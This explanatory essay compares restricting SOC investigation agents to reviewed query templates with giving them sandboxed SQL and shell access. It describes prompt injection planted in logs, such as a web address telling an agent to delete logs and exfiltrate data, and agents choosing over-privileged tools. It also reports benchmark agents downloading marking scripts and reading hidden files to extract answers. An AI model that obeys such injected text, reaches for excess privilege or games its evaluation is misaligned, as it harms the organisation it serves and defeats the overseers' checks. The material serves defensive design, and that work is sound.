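# Restricting LLM agents to predefined queries: effects on accuracy and on harm from misuse

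## Least privilege, security operations and tool-using agents

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computer systems and investigates alerts from its detection software. Analysts search the organisation's logs through a SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects them in one place. They first triage each alert, either dismissing it or passing it on for further investigation. For familiar kinds of alert, they may follow a playbook, a procedure written in advance. There are usually more alerts than analysts have time to read, so researchers and vendors are building LLM agents to share the work. An LLM agent is a large language model run in a loop in which it requests actions, reads the results and decides what to do next. Deciding what such an agent should be allowed to do is a question of least privilege, the principle that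 a program or user should have only the permissions its job needs.

A security alert may contain only the words "Suspicious behaviour" and the name of a web server. The agent has to find out whether somebody is attacking the server, using a database of network events and a few text files. One design gives the agent a database login and a shell for running operating-system commands, so it can write any database query in SQL and run any command that its credentials allow. Another design gives it only a few queries that an engineer wrote and reviewed beforehand, such as one that ranks the addresses behind the most alerts, and grep, a Unix command that finds lines of text matching a pattern. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) built something close to the second design for this same alert, but also let the model write one optional query.

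An agent with open access can investigate any lead, but it can also delete the logs if its login permits deletion. Restricting it to a short list of predefined queries prevents it from deleting anything, though it may miss an attack whose traces none of those queries would return. Engineers disagree about which risk to accept. Some favour the fixed list, others would keep the general tools and run them in a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what code inside it can reach), and others would change the agent's permissions for each task.

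### The principle and its companions

The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), set out eight design principles for secure systems. The one that concerns agents most directly is least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges needed to complete the job. Their main reason was that this limits the damage an accident or error can cause. They added that fewer privileges mean fewer interactions among privileged programs, which makes improper uses less likely, and that investigators have fewer programs to examine after a misuse. These reasons apply even if a program is just buggy, not malicious, so the principle suits agents well, because a language model can go wrong without an attacker.

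Three of the other principles bear on the choice between the two designs. Fail-safe defaults means that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, compares this to a shop's emergency exit, which doesn't let anyone in from the street. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that somebody soon notices a missing entry in a permit list, because the system refuses a legitimate request, while a missing entry in a ban list allows something harmful and may go unnoticed. A set of reviewed queries is a permit list, and a filter that rejects any SQL containing the word DELETE is a ban list.

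The argument fits agents a little less well than people. A human analyst who lacks a query complains, but an agent may write its verdict with less evidence, so the missing query can go unnoticed too.

Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed after it. A single check at login is therefore not enough for an agent, because the model may read text written by an attacker between one request and the next.

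Economy of mechanism means keeping the protective parts of a system small and simple. Normal use doesn't reveal flaws that allow forbidden access, because normal users don't attempt it, so someone has to find those flaws by reading the code line by line. A reviewer can do this for a ten-line query, but can't read in advance every statement a model might compose. An operator who allows free-form SQL therefore has to rely on the database's permission system and any filter in front of it, which may be very good but are much larger than a ten-line query and harder to review.

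### Permission and authority

"Privilege" can mean either permission or authority, as Miller and Shapiro call them in *Paradigm Regained*, a paper on access control. A program's permissions cover what it may do directly to an object, while its authority covers everything it can bring about, including effects it reaches through other programs. In their example, Alice is allowed to read a system's password file and to send Bob messages, but Bob is not allowed to read the file. If Alice sends him copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file without the permission.

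The same gap between permission and authority can exist in a security operations center (SOC). Suppose an agent may only search logs and file verdicts, while a separate program blocks every address the agent labels malicious. The agent then has the authority to cut off a customer, even though it has no permission to change the firewall.

Miller and Shapiro also show that the way a program receives its inputs affects how much authority it needs. The Unix command cp copies files by name, so it needs permission to open any file its user might name. The command cat can do the same job with two files that the shell has already opened, so in principle it needs access only to those two. A tool that accepts free-form SQL resembles cp, because its login must cover every table that a legitimate query might need. In a query template, an engineer has already chosen the table and the model fills in only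 named values, such as an address or a time, so the engineer can restrict the template's login to that table.

Miller and Shapiro find it unclear whether the 1975 principle of least privilege means least permission or least authority, and they consider the difference enormous. Authority is the better measure of potential harm. An operator who counts only the tools on an agent's list will underestimate the harm the agent can do if its output triggers other programs.

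### How an agent acts

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that work for a user by calling tools repeatedly in a loop. A tool is an operation that software outside the model, called the host, carries out at the model's request. The host first puts a description of each available tool in the model's input. To call a tool, the model writes a short structured text with the tool's name and the values to pass to it. The host runs the operation and adds the result to the input, and the model continues from there. One of the agents in *LEGION* (2026), a benchmark for security investigation, works in fixed rounds. In each round it writes out its reasoning, calls one or more tools and reads the results. Its tools cover the SIEM, identity records, the email gateway and several other systems. The agent's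 plan is its choice of which tools to call, with which values and in what order.

The model never accesses the database directly. It emits a request, and the host executes it with credentials the host holds, so the host can check the request first. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that every request should be authorized at this point. They define a tool call as any request through the model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit information, including a plain log search.

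Many agents start with far more tools than any one task needs, partly for convenience. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic launched in 2024, lets a developer connect an agent to collections of tools. According to Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, most MCP clients load every tool definition at the start. With thousands of tools, a model has to process hundreds of thousands of tokens (the fragments of text that models read) before it reaches the user's request. Anthropic's remedy is to let agents find and load tools on demand, an approach it develops further in *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*. In one example, this cut the load from 150,000 tokens to 2,000. Loading fewer definitions saves money and time, but an agent that can search the whole catalogue can still call any tool in it.

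Christodorescu and colleagues point to a deeper difficulty, which is that an agent's task isn't known until the user describes it. The developer of a phone app, by contrast, knows what the app is for and can list its permissions before anyone installs it. For example, an agent asked to comment on one issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, needs permission to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write. An operator who can't foresee the next request has an incentive to enable everything. Alert investigation is probably easier, because much of the work repeats and an engineer can guess many of the questions in advance.

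Surplus tools matter more because agents don't reliably avoid using them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, which tests whether agents choose an ordinary tool or a more powerful one when either can complete the task. Agents commonly chose the powerful tool, and did so more often after an ordinary tool failed temporarily. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) ran all 544 ToolPrivBench scenarios on eight models. In one scenario, the agent has to record an employee's new manager. Three tools do this through the normal personnel system, with its validation and audit log, and three others bypass those safeguards, for instance by writing straight to the employee database. Parkinson and colleagues labelled every tool with its level of privilege and instructed the models to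 prefer the lowest. In the best case, this raised the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models have since overtaken these, so current rates may differ.

Taking the tools away works better. In a small controlled test in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026), agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in 40% of runs. A tighter list of allowed tools ended that behaviour, but task success fell by 10%.

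Attackers can also exploit surplus tools through prompt injection, which means placing text in data that the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. A SOC agent is unusually exposed to this because attackers choose part of what the logs record, such as the web address they request or the username they type at a login page. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) connects this with the confused deputy, an older problem in computer security in which an outsider tricks a program into misusing its legitimate authority. In the test from *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, agents followed injected instructions in 90% of runs, and a content filter reduced the unsafe behaviour by only 44%. The weakness is hard to train away because it is useful for agents to change course in response to text they find, as when an agent reads one GitLab issue,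 learns that it depends on another and decides to read that one too.

### Where an operator can narrow privilege

An operator can restrict which tools an agent sees, which individual calls it can make, what arguments those calls can take, what data comes back, and what the agent can delegate to other agents.

Iyer and Babu treat every visible tool as temporary authority granted to the agent. An agent summarising an email doesn't need tools for sending, forwarding or deleting mail. If it can see those tools while reading an attacker's message, the defence depends entirely on the model refusing to misuse them. Hiding a tool protects only if the host also rejects calls to hidden tools, since the model could otherwise call one by name. An attacker can still misuse the tools that remain visible or supply them with bad values.

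Checking each individual call addresses some of that. Surapani and colleagues stress that a valid credential is not enough, because the action also has to fall within what a person delegated. For example, a host could let an agent search logs at any time but let it disconnect a machine from the network only after an analyst has approved that specific request.

The arguments of a tool call, meaning the values passed to the tool, can greatly change what the call does. The test system in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) includes a tool that fetches alerts by rule, machine and time window. A call covering one machine for one hour is a small lookup, but the same tool could bulk-export a year of alerts from every machine unless the host caps the values. Free-form SQL is the extreme case because the argument is itself a small program. An operator who sees only that the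 agent called the "run SQL" tool can tell almost nothing about what the agent did.

Another approach is to limit the data returned to the agent. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate component that gives a short-lived agent only the facts its task requires, after which the system discards the agent. Anthropic describes a similar method to reduce costs, in which an agent's code filters a spreadsheet of 10,000 rows and shows the model five. But the model writes that filter and could have printed every row, so an operator who wants protection needs a filter outside the model's control.

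Delegation can undo all the other protections. Agents may hand parts of a job to other agents, which can have their own credentials and memories. Surapani and colleagues describe a well-formed system as one in which authority only shrinks as it passes down the chain. If an agent that can only search logs may ask a second agent with a shell to inspect a server, the first agent has gained much of what the shell can do, as in the Alice and Bob example.

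### Four kinds of harm

Saltzer and Schroeder used three categories of security violation: unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification of it, and unauthorised denial of its use. All three apply to an agent that investigates alerts, and there is also a fourth harm.

Unwanted changes to systems include a deleted log, a disabled account or a command that alters the machine under investigation. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) ranks agents on a five-step scale by the actions they can take. The scale runs from only reasoning over the text they receive, through reading outside sources, to making changes that are hard to undo. An agent limited to reviewed read-only queries is on the third step, while an agent with a shell may be on the fifth, depending on its credentials.

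Read-only access does not prevent an agent from disclosing data to people with no right to it, because the agent can still pass on what it reads. Security logs contain usernames, internal addresses and occasionally a password that someone typed into the wrong field.

An agent can cause denial of use by overloading a system. A query over a year of logs can slow the SIEM for every analyst, and an agent can issue such queries continuously. Safeguards sometimes add to the load. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, the content filter triggered so many retries that it added more than 3,200 seconds of running time.

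The fourth harm is a wrong verdict on an alert. The agent either raises the alarm over innocent traffic or dismisses a real attack. Two of the four models that Eilertsen and colleagues tested made the second mistake in a few runs. The 1975 categories do not cover this harm, because it requires no violation. An attacker can get through even if the operator approved every query and every result stays inside the SOC. Tighter permissions can make a wrong verdict more likely if no approved query reads the table that contains evidence of the attack.

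## The case for a fixed set of reviewed queries

The most restrictive position is that an agent should choose among operations people have written and reviewed, and never write its own. In *From SQL Generation to Tool Selection*, Bogliolo (2026) writes, "Do not expose the database. Expose the domain." The domain is the activity the data describes, such as film rentals in a shop or logins in a security operations center (SOC). Some security vendors hold a similar view. According to a post on Microsoft's community site, "AI is most useful in a SOC when it is constrained," and Microsoft's documentation describes custom tools as "prescribing exactly what data agents can reason over". Elastic, a search and security software company, applies a related rule in its own SOC, that any check a query can resolve "should be a query, not an LLM call".

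### From a request to a query

Bogliolo calls the design the Domain-Oriented Tooling Pattern. In it, the server handles all access to the data, the stored queries contain the business rules, and an engineer defines each tool in two files that colleagues can review. One file gives the tool's name, a plain-English description, and its parameters with their types (such as text or whole number). The other contains the SQL.

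Bogliolo's example is film_stock, a tool for a sample film-rental database. It has a required text parameter, title, and an optional whole-number parameter, store_id. Suppose a customer at Store 2 asks whether "Goodfellas Salute" is in stock. The model matches the question to the tool's description and requests film_stock with the title "Goodfellas Salute" and the store_id 2. It doesn't need to know the SQL or the layout of the tables.

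The server checks the values against their declared types and opens the SQL file. In simplified form, the stored query is:

```
SELECT the film's details, total copies, available copies
FROM   the film, inventory and store tables
WHERE  the film's title contains [title]
AND    the store's number is [store_id]
LIMIT  50 rows
```

If the model leaves out store_id, the server drops the line about the store and the query covers every store. The model can therefore choose between two versions of the statement, and an engineer can read both in advance. The database counts a copy as available if no open rental refers to it, and returns one row per film and store. The model then uses the row for Store 2 to answer the customer.

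The square brackets stand for bound placeholders, which mark where values belong in a statement without making the values part of its text. Suppose someone supplies a title containing a quotation mark followed by a command to delete all rentals. If a program pasted this title into the SQL, the quotation mark would end the title early and the database could run the rest as a command. With a bound placeholder, the program sends the statement and the value separately. The Go programming language's *Avoiding SQL injection risk* explains this separation, and Aalto University's *Using Databases from Applications* describes it in a Python library. The database then searches for a film with the whole string as its title and finds none. This works whether the string came from a customer, an attacker or a confused model.

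Binding fixes the structure of the query, but a bound value can still cause problems. In film_stock, a title of just a percent sign would match every film, because SQL treats that sign as a wildcard. The row limit stops the tool from returning the whole catalogue in one call, but it doesn't cap the work the database does to find those rows, so a badly written template can still be slow.

A stored query also loses much of its protection if the server pastes values into it as text. MCP Toolbox, which turns database queries into agent tools, offers "template parameters" that can change table and column names, and its documentation warns that these make SQL injection easier. ScyllaDB's *MCP Toolbox for Databases* recommends them only for queries that need a changeable name. Elastic's published example pastes the source address from an alert into the query text. An attacker probably has little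 room to write code in an address field, but the same method would be riskier with a username, which an attacker can choose freely.

Other products use much the same parts. duckdb-mcp's *Creating Custom Tools* describes a name, a description, an SQL template and a list of typed parameters, and DBHub adds a read-only setting and an adjustable row limit. Genkit's *MCP Toolbox for Databases* describes a feature that lets the server fill in a user or customer number from the user's login token. A company that runs a SOC for several clients could use this to stop an agent from requesting one client's logs while investigating another's alert.

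### Why supporters prefer it

Supporters' main security argument is that a fixed list limits what an attacker can make the agent do. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of software security risks, advises developers in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* to avoid open-ended tools such as a shell where possible. Its example is an application that writes its output to a file. A shell tool can do this but can also run any other command, whereas a purpose-built function can only write files. OWASP also recommends logging and rate limits, but notes that these only limit the damage. Excessive agency has since risen from sixth to third place in OWASP's 2026 list, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

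The same approach works for tools that make changes. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), the model names an intended action, and separate software validates the action's arguments before filling in a command template.

A recent flaw shows a risk of free-form SQL. Amazon Web Services disclosed in *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) that a connector between agents and PostgreSQL databases had relied on an incomplete list of forbidden inputs. An attacker who placed crafted SQL in content that a user submitted might have changed data that the connector should only have read. Saltzer and Schroeder described this weakness of ban lists.

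However, AWS recommended a database login with minimal privileges rather than a set of query templates. It called this the strongest control because the database enforces the limit whatever SQL arrives. Such a login would have prevented the unauthorised changes and kept free-form queries available. Bogliolo answers that a read-only login still allows an agent to copy data in bulk or overload the database with resource-intensive queries. Templates restrict these harms too, provided that the people writing them choose sensible columns and limits. The two controls work well together, since a narrow login protects the database if a reviewer misses a flaw in a template.

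Stored queries can also improve accuracy, because the people who know the data can write each business rule once. In the film database, a rental is overdue if the customer still has the film and the rental period has passed. Models that write their own SQL often check only whether the film has been returned, so they count every current rental as overdue. A stored query applies the full rule every time. If the rule is wrong, every answer that depends on it will be wrong, but an engineer can correct it in one place.

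Elastic uses this approach to close false alarms. For alerts from services such as Okta, which manages employee logins, its software runs up to 16 fixed queries before it involves a model. One query looks for a login from the same internet address in the past 24 hours that Okta rated as low risk. If it finds one, the software closes the alert. This saves a lot of work, but an attacker who controls an employee's laptop would share that employee's address and could pass this check. Engineers therefore have to decide which alerts each check can safely close. Elastic's engineers do this by tagging their detection rules.

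Bogliolo also argues that templates make failures easier to find. A model that writes SQL can go wrong in many ways, such as inventing a column, joining tables incorrectly or omitting a condition. If the model selects a tool instead, it can pick the wrong one, leave out a value or supply a wrong value. The log then contains a tool name and a few values, which an analyst can check quickly.

*Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* (2026) found that models struggled with syntax, operators and field order when they wrote SIEM queries freely. Its system constrains the model with the query language's syntax and relevant examples, and 88% of the resulting queries ran without changes, but a query that runs can still answer the wrong question. An engineer can test a stored query before an agent uses it. But testing doesn't prevent the agent from choosing the wrong stored query, and the result will look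 normal to anyone who doesn't check which query it chose.

Finally, templates may allow an operator to use a smaller model, which Bogliolo calls "Model Demotion". With a template, the model only has to recognise the request and extract a few values, rather than understand the tables and write correct SQL. In Bogliolo's own benchmark, four small models all scored higher with well-designed tools than with free-form SQL. Bogliolo presents this as a rule of thumb for routine requests and does not extend it to open-ended analysis.

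A smaller model is cheaper, and an organisation can run it on its own computers, which matters when the logs are sensitive. The case for fixed queries is weaker for an organisation that already uses a leading model, since that model may write good SQL anyway. Cost can still matter, because a security operations centre may process tens of thousands of alerts a month.

### The action-selector pattern

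Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe a stricter version of this design in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model. They recommend building agents for particular applications instead, and accepting that these agents can't do everything. Their basic rule is that untrusted text an agent has read must have no way to trigger a harmful action.

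The simplest of their six patterns is the action-selector, in which the model translates a request into one or more actions from a predefined list. An action can be a fixed SQL query with placeholders. A customer service agent, for instance, might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the password settings.

The pattern also prevents the results of an action from returning to the model, so the model never reads instructions that an attacker has hidden in the database. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call one such design "trivially immune" to prompt injection, although the user's own request can still contain an attack.

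They acknowledge the pattern's drawbacks. One of their case studies is an assistant that finds and organises files, such as every PDF related to tax. They write that with predefined commands, most of the work moves into designing the commands, and the assistant loses most of the benefit of a model that can search by meaning. In another case study, a furniture shop's chatbot accepts only requests similar to those on an approved list, so it wrongly refuses reasonable requests that the developers didn't think of.

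The loss would be greater in an alert investigation, where each result helps determine the next query. An analyst who finds a suspicious address will want to know which machines contacted it, and then which programs on those machines made the connection. An agent that never reads its results can't choose queries this way. Most investigation agents with query templates therefore send the results back to the model, as Bogliolo's film tools do, and give up the action-selector's immunity. Text planted in a log by an attacker might lead such an agent to choose an irrelevant template or ignore what it has found, but the agent still can't rewrite the query.

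Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose keeping database content away from the model that writes the code, rather than using the action-selector, in their own example of an agent that answers questions from SQL databases. They concede that the agent can then no longer judge whether the data is sufficient to answer the question.

### Questions that no template covers

The obvious objection is that somebody will eventually need a query nobody has written. *SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of earlier security tools, whose rigid templates adapt poorly to new threats.

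Bogliolo's reply is that engineers can add templates. When a request falls outside the list, the system passes it to an engineer, who writes a new query, has it reviewed and adds it as a tool the agent can use from then on. Bogliolo expects templates to cover about 95% of requests and the rest to go through this process. The 95% figure is a rule of thumb and does not come from counting requests at a real organisation. The share could be quite different in a SOC, where attackers have a reason to do things that the defenders haven't anticipated.

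Li and colleagues worked with the SOC of a large internet company. In their sample of 596 alerts, more than half were of a kind that had not occurred before, and most of the attacks finished within four hours. If a query is missing and the review of a new template takes a day, the template will come too late for the current attack, though it will help with the next one. An analyst would have to run the query by hand in the meantime.

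A new kind of alert doesn't always need a new kind of query, though. Li and colleagues' system, SherAgent, gives the model SQL templates for events involving programs, files and network connections, and the model fills in conditions such as a file name and a time range. If the search finds nothing, the model can broaden it by dropping the file's extension or searching the parent folder. In one case, an attacker had disguised a malicious script as a text document and later renamed it. The log was missing the record of the script being run, but SherAgent traced the script back to the original document.

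SherAgent found the attack's correct entry point in 92.2% of 175 test cases, compared with 61.1% for the company's earlier LLM system, which wrote queries with little guidance. The improvement can't be credited to templates alone, because SherAgent also filtered its results and kept a structured record of each investigation. The results suggest that a few flexible templates can cover many unfamiliar attacks. They don't show that a server-enforced list would do as well, because SherAgent's templates are part of the model's instructions and the model still writes the final SQL. An engineer could build the same options into stored queries, for example with a parameter for part of a file name, but would have to anticipate which options the agent will need.

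The reply also depends on the agent reporting when no query fits, which it may fail to do. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies released joint guidance on AI agents in May 2026 (CISA, 2026). The version from ASD's ACSC, the Australian partner, recommends that agents stop by default in uncertain cases and refer them to a person. A simple way to do this would be to give the query agent a tool for reporting that no available query fits.

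Bogliolo accepts that free-form SQL is still better for exploring data, especially when the user is an expert and mistakes have minor consequences. An organisation could offer both kinds of access, with different credentials for different people. Elastic also doesn't use fixed queries for everything. After the initial checks, specialised agents investigate the harder alerts, and the agent for Apple computers can query those machines' activity records. Its instructions contain example queries and list the fields to keep and the data to leave alone, so the model evidently writes at least part of each query.

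### Keeping the list up to date

The second objection is that writing and maintaining the queries takes too much work. Li and colleagues call the cost of having experts write queries by hand prohibitive. A SOC may need dozens of them. Elastic's software, for example, gathers background information from more than 20 data sources for the alerts that remain after its first checks. Queries also go out of date. If a software supplier changes the label on failed logins, a query that searches for the old label will return nothing, and the agent may conclude that no logins failed.

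Incomplete or outdated lists of permitted tools may also give agents more access than their operators intended, according to the joint guidance. It recommends checking approved tools and their versions regularly, so upkeep includes removing templates that agents no longer need.

Supporters can reply that many SOCs already do much of this work. Analysts save useful queries for their playbooks and have to update them whether or not an agent uses them. *Microsoft Sentinel MCP server* (Amdursky, 2025) announces a feature that turns a saved query into an agent tool with one click. When an analyst edits the saved query, the tool changes with it. This removes most of the extra work, but a mistaken edit reaches every connected agent, so the SOC needs to review edits as carefully as the original queries. Bogliolo's design keeps each tool in files that engineers can review and test before release,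 which is slower but makes an unreviewed change less likely.

Bogliolo also points out that free-form SQL takes repeated effort of its own, because the model has to work out the database's structure again for every request. Bogliolo suggests having software draft new templates, with a person approving each before use, which could further reduce the effort templates require.

Even if drafting templates takes little effort, each one added to the list gives the model another chance to choose wrongly. Bogliolo's benchmark had only five tools, so its results can't show how well a model would choose among the dozens that a SOC might need.

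## The case for general tools in an isolated environment

Other engineers replace the long list of tools with two or three very general ones, usually SQL, a shell and a directory of files, and let the agent write any query or command. For safety, they give it a read-only database login and run it on an isolated machine that holds no passwords and has no internet access. Supporters think that capable models investigate better this way, and that restricting the environment protects more reliably than restricting the tools.

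### What general tools make possible

Investigations raise questions that a tool's designers did not foresee. In *LLMs Are Good at SQL. We Gave Ours Terabytes of CI Logs*, Luzzardi gives this as a reason to let an agent write its own SQL queries. The agent searches logs for Mendral, a company that diagnoses failures in CI (continuous integration, the automatic building and testing of software after each change). A fixed tool that returned a job's failure rate would answer only the questions its designers expected, whereas SQL "lets it ask questions we never thought of". In one case, the agent used about a dozen queries over hundreds of millions of log lines to trace an unreliable test to a software update three weeks earlier.

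Mendral's agent wrote 52,312 queries in 8,534 sessions. It usually started with queries on a summary of jobs that took little compute, and moved to the raw logs when it found something odd, much as a security analyst would. But 63% of the queries used the job summary to answer questions like how often a job fails, and a template could answer many of those. The figures show that open SQL is practical at this scale, but they don't show that it finds more than a fixed list of queries would, because Luzzardi didn't test one on the same failures.

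An agent can also combine general tools. It can use grep to find failed logins in a file, pass the matching lines to a command that extracts the addresses, and pass those to another that counts them. An engineer who offers only templates has to foresee that combination. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, rose from 45.3% to 61.6% when it could write code to filter the output of its tools.

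Models have also been trained on a great deal of code, SQL and shell commands, so an agent can use grep with no instructions. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) contrasts this with custom tools, which are new to the model, so it has to infer what values to supply from each tool's description.

Finally, custom tools can become a hindrance as models change, because engineers often build them around a weakness of the current model. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended long tasks early as it approached the limit on how much text it could process, so the company's engineers added software that periodically cleared that text. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have the problem, so the software became useless. This argument is weaker against query templates, because a template that defines an overdue rental supplies a fact about the business that a better model would still need.

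Microsoft's *SQL query generation from natural language* (2026) found that an agent was much more accurate on poorly documented databases when it could explore the data before answering. The agent, which used GPT-5 Mini, reached 76.9% accuracy when it could run trial queries and look at the results, and 38.5% when it couldn't. But the paper also has evidence for templates. Databricks' Genie, a different system, improved from 69.2% to 88.5% after the engineers stored corrected SQL for reuse, which is close to what supporters of templates recommend.

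### Coding agents and the plain shell

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) argued that language models need their own interface to a computer, just as people do. The paper's agent had special commands to search a set of files, view 100 lines at a time and replace a range of lines. If an edit broke the program's syntax, the software discarded it and showed the model the error. With GPT-4 Turbo, the agent fixed 18% of 300 real software bugs, compared with 11% for an agent that had only a Linux shell.

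The design of the commands mattered a lot. One version of the search tool showed results one at a time, and the model tended to read every one until it ran out of budget. The agent fixed 12% of the bugs with that version, compared with 15.7% with no special search tool.

Members of the same project later released mini-SWE-agent, which has no tool except a shell. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* used it to test models on 500 bugs of the same kind, and Claude Opus 5 fixed 97% of them. Vals AI has since retired the benchmark because the top scores are near the maximum. Most of the rise since 2024 must come from better models, and the two sets of bugs aren't identical, but the special commands are no longer necessary for this work. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% with only a shell and 85.8% in Claude Code, Anthropic's full coding product, and GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% with only a shell and 76.4% in OpenAI's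 Codex. However, the shell-only runs cost two to three times as much, so the comparison somewhat favors the shell.

This history is weaker evidence about restriction than it seems. Yang and colleagues added their commands to a shell and left the ordinary Linux commands available, so both of their agents had open access. *SWE-MILE* (2026) also cites Agentless, which replaced the agent's free choice of actions with a fixed sequence of finding, repairing and checking, and was competitive with the open-ended agents of its time.

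In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on office work with and without a shell. One set of 174 tasks took place in a simulated software company and included screening CVs against hiring requirements from a chat. On these tasks, both models scored about 45% with a catalogue of 60 purpose-built tools and no shell. With only a shell, Opus 4.8 scored 69.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 67.1%. On 480 tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law, the shell's advantage was smaller, at 7.4 and 4.8 percentage points respectively. Giving the models both the shell and the catalogue didn't improve their scores over the shell alone.

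Part of that gain probably came from wider access. The catalogue covered the services each task needed but not everything a shell could reach, and many of the failures without a shell were incomplete work or access problems. Mak and colleagues also let the models write programs that could call only the catalogue's tools. The models scored 52.9% and 45.1% in that setting, so writing code was not enough by itself, although over a third of the calls failed.

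### Vercel's data agent

The best-known case for general tools in database work comes from Vercel, a company that hosts websites. Its internal agent, d0, answers employees' questions about company data by writing SQL. AI Council's *We Solved Agent Building* reports that d0 handles more than 1,200 requests a day. Qu's *We Removed 80% of Our Agent's Tools* describes how Vercel rebuilt it. The old version had 17 tools for jobs such as searching the list of tables, finding how two tables connect and checking SQL syntax. The new version has two tools, a shell and one that runs SQL.

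The agent uses the shell to read and search a directory of files that describe the data, including what each column means and how to calculate each business measure. It then writes its query. Vercel reported that the success rate rose from 80% to 100% and the average time per question fell from 274.8 to 77.4 seconds.

Those percentages come from five questions. The old version answered four and the new one answered all five. An agent that answers 80% of such questions in the long run would get five out of five about a third of the time, so the difference could easily be luck. The averages are also hard to interpret. The old version's reported average is about 12 steps, but one of the five questions took it 100 steps, which alone would bring the average to at least 20. ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* (2025) suggests that a newer model may explain part of the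 improvement, but Qu's code lists Claude Opus 4.5 for both versions.

More importantly for the choice between templates and open access, the old version could already run SQL the model had written. One of its 17 tools was ExecuteSQL, which the new version kept. Vercel therefore compared two ways of helping a model write its own queries, and neither agent was limited to a list of reviewed ones. Vercel also describes moving d0 away from separate functions for each business measure, which were much closer to templates, but the five-question test didn't measure that change.

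Qu acknowledges that the new design depends on Vercel's files already being clear and consistent, and warns that an agent given badly named, undocumented data would just produce wrong queries faster. The agent also used the shell only to read documentation, and used SQL to query the data. That division was probably sensible, since a shell alone did much worse than SQL in the first round of a comparison by the evaluation company Braintrust, which Vercel published as *Testing if "bash is all you need"*.

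### How the isolation works

Consider again the alert that contains only "Suspicious behaviour" and the name of a web server. An operator who wants the agent to investigate with free-form SQL starts by deciding which data it may read. In PostgreSQL, a common database system, the setup could look like this:

```
CREATE VIEW agent_events AS
  SELECT time, machine, source_address, action
  FROM   network_events
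  WHERE  client = 'Client A';

GRANT SELECT ON agent_events TO soc_agent;
```

A view is a stored query that behaves like a table. This one leaves out other clients' events and any column that might contain a password. The last line lets the agent's login, soc_agent, read the view. If the login has no other permissions, the agent can filter, group and count these events in any way, but it can't change them or read the full table behind the view.

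Other databases need different settings. The *Atlas survey* (2026) advises MySQL users not to grant read access to every database at once, because that includes system tables, and to confirm before an agent uses the login that inserts, updates and deletes fail. SQLite has no user accounts, so a program has to open the file in read-only mode or install a function that approves each operation before the statement runs. Agno's *Safe data access* warns that PostgreSQL's search path determines where the database looks first for a table but does not restrict access.

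The shell runs in a separate container, a lightweight isolated environment that the operator can delete after each alert. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why credentials should stay out of the container. In an early design, Anthropic ran Claude's code in the same container as the access tokens, so an injected instruction only had to get Claude to read them. Anthropic considered giving the tokens narrower permissions, but that would have meant guessing what an increasingly capable model couldn't do with them. Instead, it moved the tokens to a store outside the container, and a separate program now attaches them to approved requests. A SOC could handle SQL the same way, with the host running each query and copying the results into the container.

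The container should also have no outbound network connection. Mak and colleagues found this necessary during development, when agents with a shell downloaded the benchmark's marking scripts from a public site and extracted the answers. Other agents read the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of asking them questions. Blocking the site stopped the downloads but not the file reading, so they also had to encrypt the files.

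Time limits protect the database from heavy queries. At Mendral, 1,029 queries each scanned more than a billion rows, and half of these took over 31 seconds. A 30-second limit would have reduced this load but cut off some of the deepest searches. The host should enforce the limit, because a PostgreSQL user can switch off the database's own time limit with a single command. Row limits keep one answer from flooding the model with text. IPVM's *Every LLM Tool Call Needs an Output Budget* recommends limiting output mainly to control costs. To prevent bulk copying, an operator also needs a limit on the whole investigation, since the agent can otherwise request the next batch of rows.

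Now suppose the attacker has requested a web address containing an instruction to delete the day's logs and send a copy to an outside server. If the model follows the instruction, the database rejects the deletion because the login lacks permission, and the upload fails because the container cannot connect to outside servers. Any files the agent has altered are discarded with the container. The attacker may still have wasted the agent's time or distorted its verdict.

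### Least privilege without a short tool list

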